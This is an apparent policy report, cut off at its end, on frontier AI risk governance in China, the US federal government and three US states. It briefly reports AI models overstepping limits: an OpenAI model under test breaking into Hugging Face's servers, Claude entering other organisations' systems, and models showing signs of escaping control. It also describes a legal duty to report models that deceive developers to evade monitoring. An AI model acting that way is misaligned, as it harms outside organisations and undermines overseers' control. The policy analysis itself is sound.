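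In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments arranged by a state-backed industry alliance. They promised to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterwards, including with adversarial tests. The commitments were updated in July 2025 to include closer attention to misuse in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed. Zhang and colleagues note that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills but has not published the results. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the tests were demanding or whether the company would have delayed a release because of them.

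Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, published a much more specific document with Concordia AI in July 2025. Their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework sets two kinds of threshold:

- **Yellow lines** give early warning. A developer whose model approaches one should add safeguards and oversight before continuing.
- **Red lines** mark unacceptable risk. A model that crosses one may face limits on release or further development.

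For biology, one red line is making harmful agents easier to obtain and spread. The framework recommends measuring this with existing tests such as WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, and LAB-Bench, which covers research tasks such as planning laboratory protocols. High scores would be a reason for concern but would not show that a novice could make a pathogen with the model's help. The framework is voluntary and, like the EU's Code, also covers cyberattacks and loss of control.

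Concordia AI also runs a platform that monitors frontier risks. Its August 2026 update, listed by AI Safety in China, reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold.

Some Chinese experts rank these dangers lower. In late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged that people could lose control of artificial general intelligence, but AI Safety in China reports that the think tank gave this risk medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. The government's arms-control white paper from the same period mentioned AI in connection with dual-use chemicals, but not its other possible contributions to weapons or cyberattacks.

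A year later, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) ranked the risks in much the same order. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led the group that wrote the report for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China. The group included staff from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei as well as foreign researchers. The report listed "catastrophic and existential risks", including threats to humanity's long-term survival, as one of five areas of concern. It treated crime, false information and failures in critical systems as more pressing because these had already hurt people. For catastrophic and existential risks, it recommended dangerous-capability tests before deployment, with thresholds set in advance and a way to shut the system down.

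### The promise of an AI law

On 3 November 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said it would speed up AI legislation. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of its high-technology department, promised safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI systems. ifeng's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026) reports that developers and operators would have to manage risks better and disclose dangers, incidents and vulnerabilities. They would also get transition periods to reduce the cost of compliance, and "sandboxes" where companies can test products under lighter rules.

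China still has no single national AI law, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported. The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a draft, but the 2025 plan did not. TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* reported that the planning agency promised on 31 July 2026 to speed up work on the law, in a statement that also celebrated ten billion downloads of Chinese models. Given this history, such promises are only modest evidence that a law is near. Nobody has said whether it would require tests for severe risks.

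Wang also mentioned several AI safety incidents around the world in 2026, and argued that no company, industry or country could solve the problem alone. ifeng's examples involved American companies. During testing, an OpenAI model had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic had found three cases in which Claude entered other organisations' systems. Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026) reports that Wang also said a Chinese model had helped to deal with an international security emergency. Chinese officials could therefore discuss AI escaping control without admitting that any Chinese company had a problem.

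### The essay in *Qiushi*

In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (roughly, "How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), published on 16 November 2026, Qing Yuan (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints (脱离人类约束). Qing Yuan also warns that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), when AI improves itself so quickly that its abilities far outgrow those of people, it might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival (威胁人类生存).

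Western researchers have made essentially the same argument for decades, including the point that an AI could have the wrong goals without anyone intending it. The LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026) quotes Matt Sheehan as calling this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

It is also a single sentence in a long essay, near the end of a paragraph that first covers deepfakes of politicians, automated attacks on cities' water and electricity systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan uses all of these to argue that no country can manage AI alone. The next paragraph is about inequality and cites World Bank figures that put a few developed countries' share at 87 percent of large models and 91 percent of the industry's venture capital.

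Later in the essay, Qing Yuan accuses "individual countries", clearly meaning the United States, of repeatedly imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs outside the United Nations. The essay calls for safety red lines and permanent human control over AI, but does not say where the lines should be. Qing Yuan recommends that governments begin with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. Cooperating on these subjects is a sensible way to build trust, but it would do very little to stop an intelligence explosion.

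### Concern, control or diplomacy

The best evidence that some of the concern is sincere comes from the scientists who advise the leadership. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, publicly warned three months later that AI could escape control by improving itself, according to AI Safety in China's *World AI Conference Recap*. The preface to Framework 3.0 now describes the same mechanism. What Zheng told the Politburo is not public, so this evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive. Three other prominent Chinese academics, Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zhang Yaqin, co-wrote a 2024 *Science* article with Western colleagues on managing extreme AI risks, according to Tsinghua University's *我院薛澜教授加入25位专家学者联名在Science杂志发表重磅文章* (2024).

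The warnings have also reached domestic readers. In January 2026 the Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, published a conversation about superintelligence between its commentator Peng Fei and the AI researcher Zeng Yi. The English version, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), says it is better to "slow down a bit" for safety than to risk an irreversible situation. Since the conversation was printed for Chinese officials and newspaper readers, such warnings are probably not meant only to impress foreign diplomats.

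*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects statements like these as evidence that Beijing wants to cooperate. MIRI is an American non-profit that campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence, and it chose statements that support its case. Other statements point the opposite way. In June 2026 *Qiushi*'s website carried *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么*, an article by Yang Jianlei from a sister journal. Yang blamed panic about machines replacing humans on ignorance of the technology, called AI a new "production tool", and warned that such misconceptions could lead to strategic misjudgement. This article and the essay on human survival appeared five months apart, so either the Party's view changed quickly or, as seems more likely, its publications allow some disagreement.

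Another interpretation is that talk of dangerous AI helps the Party to justify political control. The testing standard, which lists violations of core socialist values first, and the internet regulator's role in the frameworks both support this. But the regulator could already block a chatbot for its political answers in 2023, and it did not need warnings of an intelligence explosion to justify that power. The two motives can also coexist, since a party that insists on controlling every important institution has an unusually strong reason to fear a technology that nobody controls.

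The diplomatic interpretation has better support. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, Xi (2026) called for AI to remain "always under human control" and, in the same paragraph, urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept", Beijing's usual complaint about American chip restrictions. Qing Yuan's essay combines the same two themes and appeared two months after Xi and President Trump agreed to set up an AI dialogue, when Beijing had good reason to present itself as the responsible party.

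However, a shorter version of the essay complicates this reading. On 27 November, *Qiushi*'s website republished the first part as *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026). The editors kept the sentence on human survival and the figures on inequality. The attack on export controls was in a later part, so it was left out, and the editors evidently thought the warning could stand without it.

The evidence suggests that Chinese officials are genuinely concerned about loss of control, that their concern has grown since 2024, and that it is still a much lower priority than development. Diplomacy affects when and how they express it. The sceptics' best argument is that China has a system for testing every public chatbot for political content but has not used it to require tests for severe risks.

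Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would be a good test of China's priorities. Sheehan and Singer found growing concern about their misuse in Framework 2.0, but these models are also one of China's greatest commercial successes. ifeng cites research showing that Chinese open models accounted for 17.1 percent of global downloads over the past year, ahead of the American share of 15.8 percent for the first time. Wang promised in November that China would keep encouraging open development. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require frontier developers to evaluate their models for catastrophic risks. If the promised law required these evaluations before a company could publish a model's weights, it would place a real burden on an industry that Beijing is trying to promote.

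## 2025 to early 2026: the White House turns from safety to competition

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Over the next fourteen months, his administration renamed the AI Safety Institute, published a plan for winning an AI "race" and tried to stop states from regulating AI developers. It also kept much of the federal work on weapons and cyberattacks, usually citing national security.

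### What lapsed in January 2025

Trump revoked Biden's AI order along with other Biden orders and memoranda, 78 in total by his count in *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The document that revoked them, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), opens with complaints about diversity programmes and border policy, so the revocation alone is weak evidence that anyone in the new White House had considered frontier risk and dismissed it. But Republicans had promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the AI order specifically, saying that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas.

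Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025) reported that the revocation immediately halted the order's main safety and transparency requirements. Developers no longer had to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations, very large computing clusters or the results of their safety tests. The institute's testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were voluntary, so they did not depend on these requirements.

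Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Its stated aim is to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The word "safe" appears in it only where it cites the title of Biden's order. Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new aim, and to write an action plan within 180 days.

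The budget office had 60 days to revise its rules for the government's own use of AI, including the 2024 memo on systems that affect people's rights or safety. The replacement memo, issued in April 2025, still required agencies to test "high-impact" systems before using them. Some protection for people claiming benefits therefore remained after the reporting duties for frontier developers ended.

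A separate Biden rule from January 2025 restricted exports of advanced chips and of some model weights, the numbers needed to copy a model. The Commerce Department announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. The law firm Pillsbury warns exporters that the rule is still legally in effect.

### The AI Safety Institute gets a new name

In February 2025, reports of coming layoffs at NIST, which housed the AI Safety Institute, alarmed people who wanted more safety work. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, told Fortune (2025) that the cuts would deprive the country of the "eyes and ears" it needed to notice nuclear and biological risks from AI.

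Some companies wanted to keep the institute too. According to Just Security's comparison of responses to a White House request for advice on the action plan, Anthropic wanted the institute left intact and given legal powers. OpenAI suggested "reimagining" it as a single "front door" to the federal government for American AI companies.

On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced a new version of the institute, close to OpenAI's. It became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), stayed inside NIST, and was made industry's main government contact for testing. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security", although the institute had never had the power to regulate anyone.

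The old tasks in this table come mainly from Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum and two summaries of the institute's May 2024 strategy: Akin's *Commerce Secretary Releases AI Safety Strategy, Announces Plan for Global Cooperation* (2024) and ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024).

| Task | AI Safety Institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | National security, public safety and individual rights | National security, with a focus on "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons |
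| Model testing | Voluntary, including tests of whether a model could act maliciously on its own | Voluntary, with no mention of models acting on their own |
| Guidance | Guidelines for evaluating models and their risks | Best practices for security, and help with voluntary industry standards |
| Foreign models | Not a stated priority | Compare them with American models and look for backdoors and foreign influence |
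| Work abroad | Help to launch a global network of safety institutes | Oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation and secure American dominance of AI standards |

Carvao (2025) sees the new name as a move away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quotes a more hopeful reaction, that the institute's "core mission" would continue. The hopeful reading is largely right about testing for weapons and cyberattacks. Carvao has the better case on individual rights, which disappeared from the office's agenda, and on diplomacy, where the office went from building a safety network to opposing other countries' rules.

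The word "demonstrable" could matter a lot for loss of control. Testers can already measure whether a model finds flaws in software, but it is much harder to demonstrate in advance whether a future model would resist its developer. Lutnick's list is open-ended, so CAISI could still study that question, but it had no explicit instruction to do so.

NIST later also dropped "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Consortium, a group of outside organisations that helps it develop measurements and guidelines. According to The National (2026), the agency wanted the name to reflect new goals, including innovation and adoption. In its call for members, NIST announced that it was restarting the consortium's group on chemical and biological security.

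### The AI Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. Its introduction announces "a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" and compares it to the space race. According to the plan, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain economic and military advantages, but it never defines victory. CNAS, a Washington defence think tank, reproduced the introduction with comments from its researchers in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). One of them, Vivek Chilukuri, writes that talk of "dominance" is hard to reconcile with the aim of getting allies to build on American technology, since those allies already worry about depending on it.

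The plan recommends that federal agencies buy large language models only from developers whose systems are objective and free from "top-down" ideological bias. It asks NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk management framework, but not the framework's advice to stop development when "catastrophic risks are present". It also asks CAISI to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

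Washington had therefore also made the political content of models a policy matter, though in a far more limited way than Beijing. China requires chatbots to pass tests before the public can use them, while an American company that fails the procurement test loses only government customers. Caleb Withers of CNAS points out that the American test will be hard to apply, because a model can pick up a political slant from its training data without anyone choosing it, and because questions about future weather trends involve climate science, a politically contested subject.

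The plan covers severe risk in the last two of its thirty policy areas, frontier model evaluations and biosecurity (full text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). According to the plan, the most powerful systems may soon create new risks from cyberattacks and from CBRN or explosive weapons. It calls for CAISI to test for these risks in partnership with developers. It also states that because American models lead, the dangers found in them probably show what foreign adversaries will soon have. This is a clever way to fit safety testing into a race, because testing an American model also provides intelligence about a future Chinese one.

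The biosecurity section is stricter. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders by comparing each requested sequence with those of known pathogens and checking who the customer is. According to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, Biden's policy already told federally funded laboratories to buy only from companies that screen. The Trump plan calls for enforcement instead of relying on voluntary assurances, and for a way to share data among suppliers, so that a suspicious customer whom one company turns away cannot just go to another. But the requirement covers only institutions with federal research money, not privately funded groups.

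The White House still treated control of AI as a research problem. America's AI Action Plan describes the inner workings of frontier systems as "poorly understood" and recommends a programme on interpretability (finding out why a model produces a given output), control and resistance to attack. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, would lead it. The plan's stated reason is that unpredictable models are hard to use in defence, where lives are at stake, but a researcher worried about extinction could want the same programme.

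The plan also recommends building data centres that can withstand attacks by foreign states and adding AI to the government's procedures for responding to cyber incidents. Researchers at IAPS, a think tank that works on AI security, welcomed both recommendations. In the introduction, the White House promises to watch for "emerging and unforeseen risks". None of this requires a frontier developer to test a model, report a danger or delay a release.

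### The order against state AI laws

By late 2025, Congress had failed at least twice to pass a moratorium on state AI laws, according to CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*. On 11 December, Trump tried another route with Executive Order 14365, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so this one tells federal agencies to put pressure on the states:

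- The attorney general must set up a task force within 30 days to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" laws within 90 days, and states on it would lose access to some federal broadband money.
- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.
- The Federal Trade Commission must explain when federal law on deception overrides state laws that require models to change truthful answers.

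White House advisers also had to draft a federal law that would replace conflicting state laws, except those on child safety and on states' own purchases of AI.

Trump gives three justifications: that fifty sets of rules are hard to follow, particularly for start-ups; that some states are forcing "ideological bias" into models; and that some regulate commerce beyond their borders. The only example he names is Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which he says might force models to produce false results, and he does not mention laws on catastrophic risk.

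State safety laws could still end up on the Commerce Department's list, which had to include laws that might make developers disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. California, for example, already required frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. The argument about false answers doesn't apply to a law like California's, because a company can describe how it tests for bioweapons without changing anything its model tells users. The argument about conflicting state rules applies more plausibly, although its strength depends on how much the states' requirements differ.

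### The March 2026 framework

The White House released the draft law on 20 March 2026 as a short list of recommendations to Congress, in seven sections. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Fox News that he wanted Congress to act "this year".

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) begins with protecting children, then covers electricity bills, copyright, free speech and jobs. It has one bullet point on frontier models, which asks Congress to ensure that national security agencies have the technical capacity to understand these models and plan for possible dangers. CSET concludes that frontier risk is not a major focus of the framework.

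The final section, which would have larger consequences, would bar states from regulating AI development, which it calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with implications for foreign policy and national security. States also could not penalise a developer for a crime someone else commits with its model. The section recommends that Congress not create a new federal body to regulate AI.

Under these recommendations, a state probably could not require companies to test whether a new model could help someone make a pathogen, because that would regulate development. It also could not penalise a developer for an attack that a customer carried out with the model. The federal government would have the authority to act, but the White House proposed no federal testing requirement. CSET infers that the administration would prefer Congress to ban such state laws and then take no further action.

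Not all Republicans agreed. Two days earlier, Senator Marsha Blackburn had released a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI developers and override state laws only where they conflicted with its protections.

### Fear, China and incumbents

The administration argues that safety rules slow American companies while Chinese ones catch up, and that they protect the largest companies from competition. Google can easily afford a reporting system that costs a few million dollars a year, but the same expense could put a start-up out of business. The action plan quotes Vice President Vance's warning in Paris that onerous regulation would "unfairly benefit incumbents" and paralyse a promising technology. Supporters of a single national standard also cite competition with China. The R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework*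 refers to a growing "AI Cold War".

These documents mostly attack "onerous" regulation in general, without mentioning fear of catastrophe. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, explicitly linked the two in October 2025, when he accused Anthropic of spreading fear to shape regulation to its own advantage.

The argument that regulation protects incumbents is strongest against broad laws such as Colorado's, which reach many smaller businesses. It is much weaker against Biden's reporting rules, because a company that can pay for a training run of 10^26 operations can also afford to report it. The argument also fits poorly with what large companies asked for. According to Just Security, Google, OpenAI and the Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, all supported overriding state AI laws. If those laws protected incumbents, we would expect at least some incumbents to defend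 them. Edwards (2025) reports in *White House unveils sweeping plan to "win" global AI race through deregulation* that critics saw the action plan itself as a favour to Big Tech.

The action plan says only that Biden's order "foreshadowed" an onerous regime, and does not estimate how much the order had slowed anyone. The Stimson Center argues that China was catching up despite its strict, centralised safety rules. This counts against the claim that safety rules make a country lose the AI race, though China's rules mostly concern content and may burden frontier developers less than demanding tests for severe risks would.

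Critics also argue that safety helps a country compete. The Stimson Center expects a serious accident to turn the public against American AI companies, while trust in their products would encourage people to use them. NTI similarly calls safeguards critical to the competitiveness of American products. This argument is plausible when a hospital is choosing between suppliers, but it is less convincing as a reason for one developer to prevent a catastrophe, because the harm would fall mostly on people who are not its customers. Such harm to others is the usual argument for regulation. Neither side has measured how much safety rules would slow development or how much trust they would create.

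### National security takes over

The Trump administration inherited a list of dangerous capabilities from Biden's and kept most of it. Officials still worried about models that help people make weapons or break into computers, and the same office in NIST still tested for them. Extinction had never been an official category in Biden's order, so Trump did not have to remove it.

Companies' duties changed far more. Under Biden, companies had to report to the government if the number of operations used in training passed a threshold. By March 2026, no federal threshold had replaced that one, and the government relied on companies to cooperate voluntarily. In November 2025, CNAS (2025) recommended that the White House prepare a plan for mandatory testing and information sharing in case voluntary cooperation failed.

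Companies had also adapted their language. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response*, a submission to the White House from the leading developers' industry group, refers to "national security and public safety risks". With this wording, an official can support tests for bioweapons as part of a race with China.

A national security framing suits some dangers better than others. Security agencies look for adversaries, and a terrorist using a chatbot is an obvious one. A model that acts against its own developer has no foreign sponsor, and a race gives the developer a reason to continue development. The action plan made that danger a research topic for the Pentagon. Cyberattacks fit the agencies' work much better, and they were the main subject of a later executive order in 2026. According to IAPS, the order set up a voluntary process for frontier developers to work with the government on the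 security implications of their models.

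## US states and Congress: catastrophic risk in law, 2024–2026

California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models, even though the White House has tried to stop states from regulating AI developers. The three laws define catastrophic risk in the same words, which cover loss of control as well as weapons. They apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and they mainly require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A stricter California bill failed in 2024, and Congress has passed nothing comparable.

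### The failure of SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in early 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million worth of computing to train. It also covered modified versions on which another company had spent at least $10 million, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Developers would have had to:

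- write a safety plan and give it to the state attorney general;
- be able to shut down any model they controlled;
- report safety incidents within 72 hours;
- hire an outside auditor every year;
- hold back a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack that caused $500 million in damage.

The vetoed California bill would have let the attorney general hold developers liable if a model under their control caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). It would also have required companies that rented out large computing clusters to check who their customers were. CSIS finds that the bill went much further than the EU's AI Act, whose negotiators never considered a shutdown requirement or duties for computing providers.

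Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported SB 1047, and Anthropic cautiously endorsed it after amendments. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. Many opponents worried about open-weight models, because developers cannot control what others do with downloaded copies. The amended bill's shutdown requirement covered only models in the developer's control, but critics still feared that the threat of liability would discourage companies from releasing weights.

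The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that a threshold based on cost and computation could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model, so it would apply strict standards even to a large system's most basic functions. The European Commission had reasoned similarly in 2021. Newsom wanted any law to rest on better evidence about where AI capabilities were heading.

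Newsom rejected the views that there was no problem to solve and that California should leave national security risks to Washington. In the previous 30 days, he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor of the bill, said in a California State Senate press release that the veto was a dangerous gamble with the public's safety.

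Newsom's objection about small models was an argument for a broader law, but the law he signed a year later has the same threshold of 10^26 operations and also applies regardless of how people use the model. The list of duties changed most, which suggests that the industry's objections to liability and shutdown mattered more than the threshold. But Newsom also had more evidence by then, from an expert report he commissioned after the veto. The report, published in June 2025, recommended transparency, outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers.

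### One definition in three states

Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the country. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

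- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- without meaningful human supervision, carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A disaster with 51 victims is closer in scale to a plane crash than to human extinction. Chin, by comparison, sets the catastrophic level at several million deaths. Because this definition does not mention extinction, legislators who consider extinction fanciful can vote for it, and many evidently did. The blog anintent, citing NBC News, reports that the Illinois bill passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5.

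If 60 users died over a year after a chatbot encouraged them to harm themselves, the definition would not cover their deaths, because they would not be a single incident and the chatbot would not have done any of the three listed things. It also omits mass manipulation, one of the EU's four mandatory risks.

Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require actual harm. For example, a developer must report the theft of its model's weights only if the theft causes death or injury, so a foreign spy agency could steal a frontier model without triggering this duty. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers must report this even if no one is harmed, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. This is probably the clearest provision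 on loss of control in any American law.

New York and Illinois copied these definitions almost word for word. Other details differ, as the laws' texts show in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315):

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
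| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Main duties apply from | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration January 2027, safety framework and audits January 2028 |
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Same | Same |
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
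| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

The laws require every frontier developer to publish basic facts about a new model (such as its intended uses), report critical incidents, and avoid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. It must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from its internal use of its models, so the laws, like the EU's Code, cover part of the period before a model's release.

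Each company decides in its framework how much risk is acceptable, much as under the EU's Code of Practice, and the state can penalise it for breaking its own rules. A company that promises less is therefore less likely to be penalised. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) says that California will have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to find violations. The fines are also small, since $1 million is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. The penalties in all three laws apply only to large developers, so smaller developers have duties but face no fines for neglecting them.

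### How New York and Illinois changed their bills

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 in a tougher form than the final law. That version would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. CSIS reports that it also contained mandatory third-party evaluations and whistleblower protections, which were later removed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, bringing the law much closer to California's, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

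Still, the amended Act is stricter than SB 53 in some respects. A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement naming its major owners and a contact person. It must also pay a share of the cost of administering the law, which gives the state money for staff. New York sends reports to its financial regulator, which has much more experience supervising powerful companies than the emergency agencies that receive reports in California and Illinois.

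Illinois is the only one of the three to require independent audits. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted safety documents, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days. My Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that late amendments clarified what audits should cover, in response to concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic and others. An auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, including its own framework, which helps catch false promises but does not establish that the model is safe.

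### An example: 5×10^25 operations

Suppose a company with annual revenue of $600 million trains a model with 5×10^25 operations. Its revenue is above the states' $500 million threshold, but the model falls short of the 10^26-operation threshold for a frontier model. If the company has no larger model and is not training one, it is not a "frontier developer", and none of the three state laws applies to it. California encourages companies to report incidents involving smaller models but does not require it.

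The model is at five times the EU's 10^25 threshold, so EU law presumes that it poses systemic risk unless the company can show otherwise. If the company offers the model in the EU, it must notify the European Commission and prepare the documentation, copyright policy and training summary required for every general-purpose model. It must also test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties apply regardless of the company's revenue, which affects only the size of any fine. A fine could reach about $18 million.

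Changing the numbers gives different results:

| Revenue | Training operations | State laws, once in force | EU, if the company offers the model there |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 million | 5×10^24 | No duties | Documentation, copyright and training summary |
| $600 million | 5×10^25 | No duties | Those three, plus all systemic-risk duties |
| $600 million | 2×10^26 | All duties | Same as above |
| $400 million | 2×10^26 | Basic transparency, incident reports and honesty about risk, with no framework or audit | Same as above |

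Later training also counts toward the threshold. If the company used another 6×10^25 operations to teach the same model to write code, the total would be 1.1×10^26, and the company would become a large frontier developer. In California and New York, a company also qualifies when it begins training a model if it intends to use enough computation to pass the threshold.

### What compute thresholds miss

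On 4 December 2026, Anthropic announced that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, quotes the company as saying that many used "considerably less", and notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Most of the year's Claude models were therefore not "frontier models" under any of the three state laws. Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer, since one model above 10^26 operations is enough. A commenter on the post guesses that its strongest models, Mythos and Fable, were above that threshold.

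Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that much of the recent progress had come from better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He expects capabilities to improve faster as AI does more of the research, even if training runs grow little. Anderljung and colleagues had warned in 2023 that better algorithms would weaken a fixed compute threshold. CSIS's count from May 2026 was consistent with that warning. By public estimates, only Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5 had passed 10^26 operations. All three came out in 2025, and companies had released stronger models since.

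McCandlish also said that the break-in at Hugging Face by an OpenAI model under test had escaped regulation because of the 10^26 threshold. A lower threshold alone might not have changed this. Under the state laws, a break-in that injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage is reportable only if the model deceived its own developer outside a test designed to provoke deception. The laws' definition of an incident may therefore leave as large a gap as their definition of a model.

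Legislators had good reason to choose training compute anyway. A company can estimate it before training begins, so it knows early which rules will apply. But outsiders cannot easily verify it, because companies keep the number secret, and Anthropic's announcement suggests that public estimates have often been too high. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition, considering both how early companies can know which rules apply and how easily outsiders can verify this. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

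Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers. Former White House adviser David Sacks objected that this was about 100 times below the leading models, which he put at roughly 10^27 (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). He also argued that small companies would bear costs that rich laboratories could easily afford. Anthropic's figures, published four days later, seriously weaken his first point, because they show that a model can be at the frontier with less than a tenth of the compute he cited. His concern about start-ups is better founded, since training gets cheaper every year and more start-ups will pass 10^25. But lawmakers could exempt them with a revenue threshold like the one the states already have.

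Another option is to measure the model instead of the computation. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to base common limits partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Unlike a count of operations, loss reflects improvements in algorithms. However, it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as coding, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

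### Bills in Congress

The main bills on severe risk in Congress have had sponsors from both parties:

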